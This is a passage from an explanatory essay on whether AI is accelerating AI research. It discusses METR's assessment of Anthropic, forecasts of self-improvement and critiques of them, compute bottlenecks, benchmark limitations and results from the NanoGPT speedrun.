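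METR's doubling doesn't determine $r$, because it compares only two periods, and a single step up to a faster, steady pace would fit the same numbers. Human research can also cause such steps. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. A pace that kept rising over several generations, with AI responsible for the later increases, would be evidence of compounding.

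### The forecasting dispute

The leaders of the AI Futures Project, which produced the "AI 2027" scenario, project runaway AI progress fairly soon, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam disputes such forecasts. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend in Anthropic's data on AI-led work. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over to AI than the first ones.

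The argument for slower progress is that compute and experiments limit it. METR notes that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising for this reason. Returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to cause such an acceleration. In terms of Amdahl's law, training runs are part of the work that doesn't speed up. Even if a model proposes ten times as many ideas, the laboratory has to test them on the same number of chips.

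METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, which is evidence against an immediate limit on the speed-up. However, METR isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Even with a firm limit on the speed-up, progress could still be rapid, since a laboratory that stayed at five times its old pace would make ten years of progress in two.

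Forecasters and their critics also disagree about how well benchmarks represent research. Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the agents' solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Both results suggest that benchmark scores overstate progress on real work, although newer models have since replaced those tested for the second result.

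Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Every automated loop needs a signal to replace human judgement, and Salvaggio argues that models can't yet supply equally good signals for all parts of their own development. In one experiment, agents received the research questions from unpublished papers and had to design and run studies to answer them. They managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio also warns that copies of the same model tend to converge on the same ideas. The training templates that a language model designed for itself in SEAL converged in a similar way.

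These are strong objections to a self-improvement loop without people. They are weaker against the speed-up that METR measured, because Anthropic's staff still choose the problems and judge the results. The company as a whole is improving itself, including its employees, chips and models. If people remain necessary for the judgement that Salvaggio describes, their time becomes one of the limits on how fast the company can improve.

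### Ordinary research, done faster

The laboratories mostly describe ordinary research and engineering, done faster with AI assistants. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by helping them and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions. The assistants rely on two methods from the earlier cases: pretraining, which gives them most of their skill, and in-context learning, which lets them pick up the details of a project from its files. Program search also contributes, as in AlphaEvolve's savings at Google. But OpenAI doesn't credit learned optimizers or machine-found learning rules in its explanation of its falling loss, and neither does METR in its public findings. Anthropic redacted the details of what drives its speed-up, so such methods may play a part that outsiders can't see.

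Ordinary research can still change how models learn, because a better training recipe improves the inner loop no matter who finds it. METR measured how well AI agents do this research on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models then tried to improve an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 per run for compute and operating costs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Older models made no improvements that held up when METR checked them.

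METR (2026) estimates that people need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1%, so the better result would have cost about $3,750 if people had produced it. The agents were cheaper than people only at budgets of $3,300 or less. These results date from July, and the laboratories have stronger models now. OpenAI thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027.

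A laboratory could measure more directly how much a better AI model helps researchers build the next one. It would give two equally skilled teams the same code and compute, but give one team last year's model and the other the newest, then compare the models they build. METR had to estimate AI's contribution while staff, methods and models were all changing at once.
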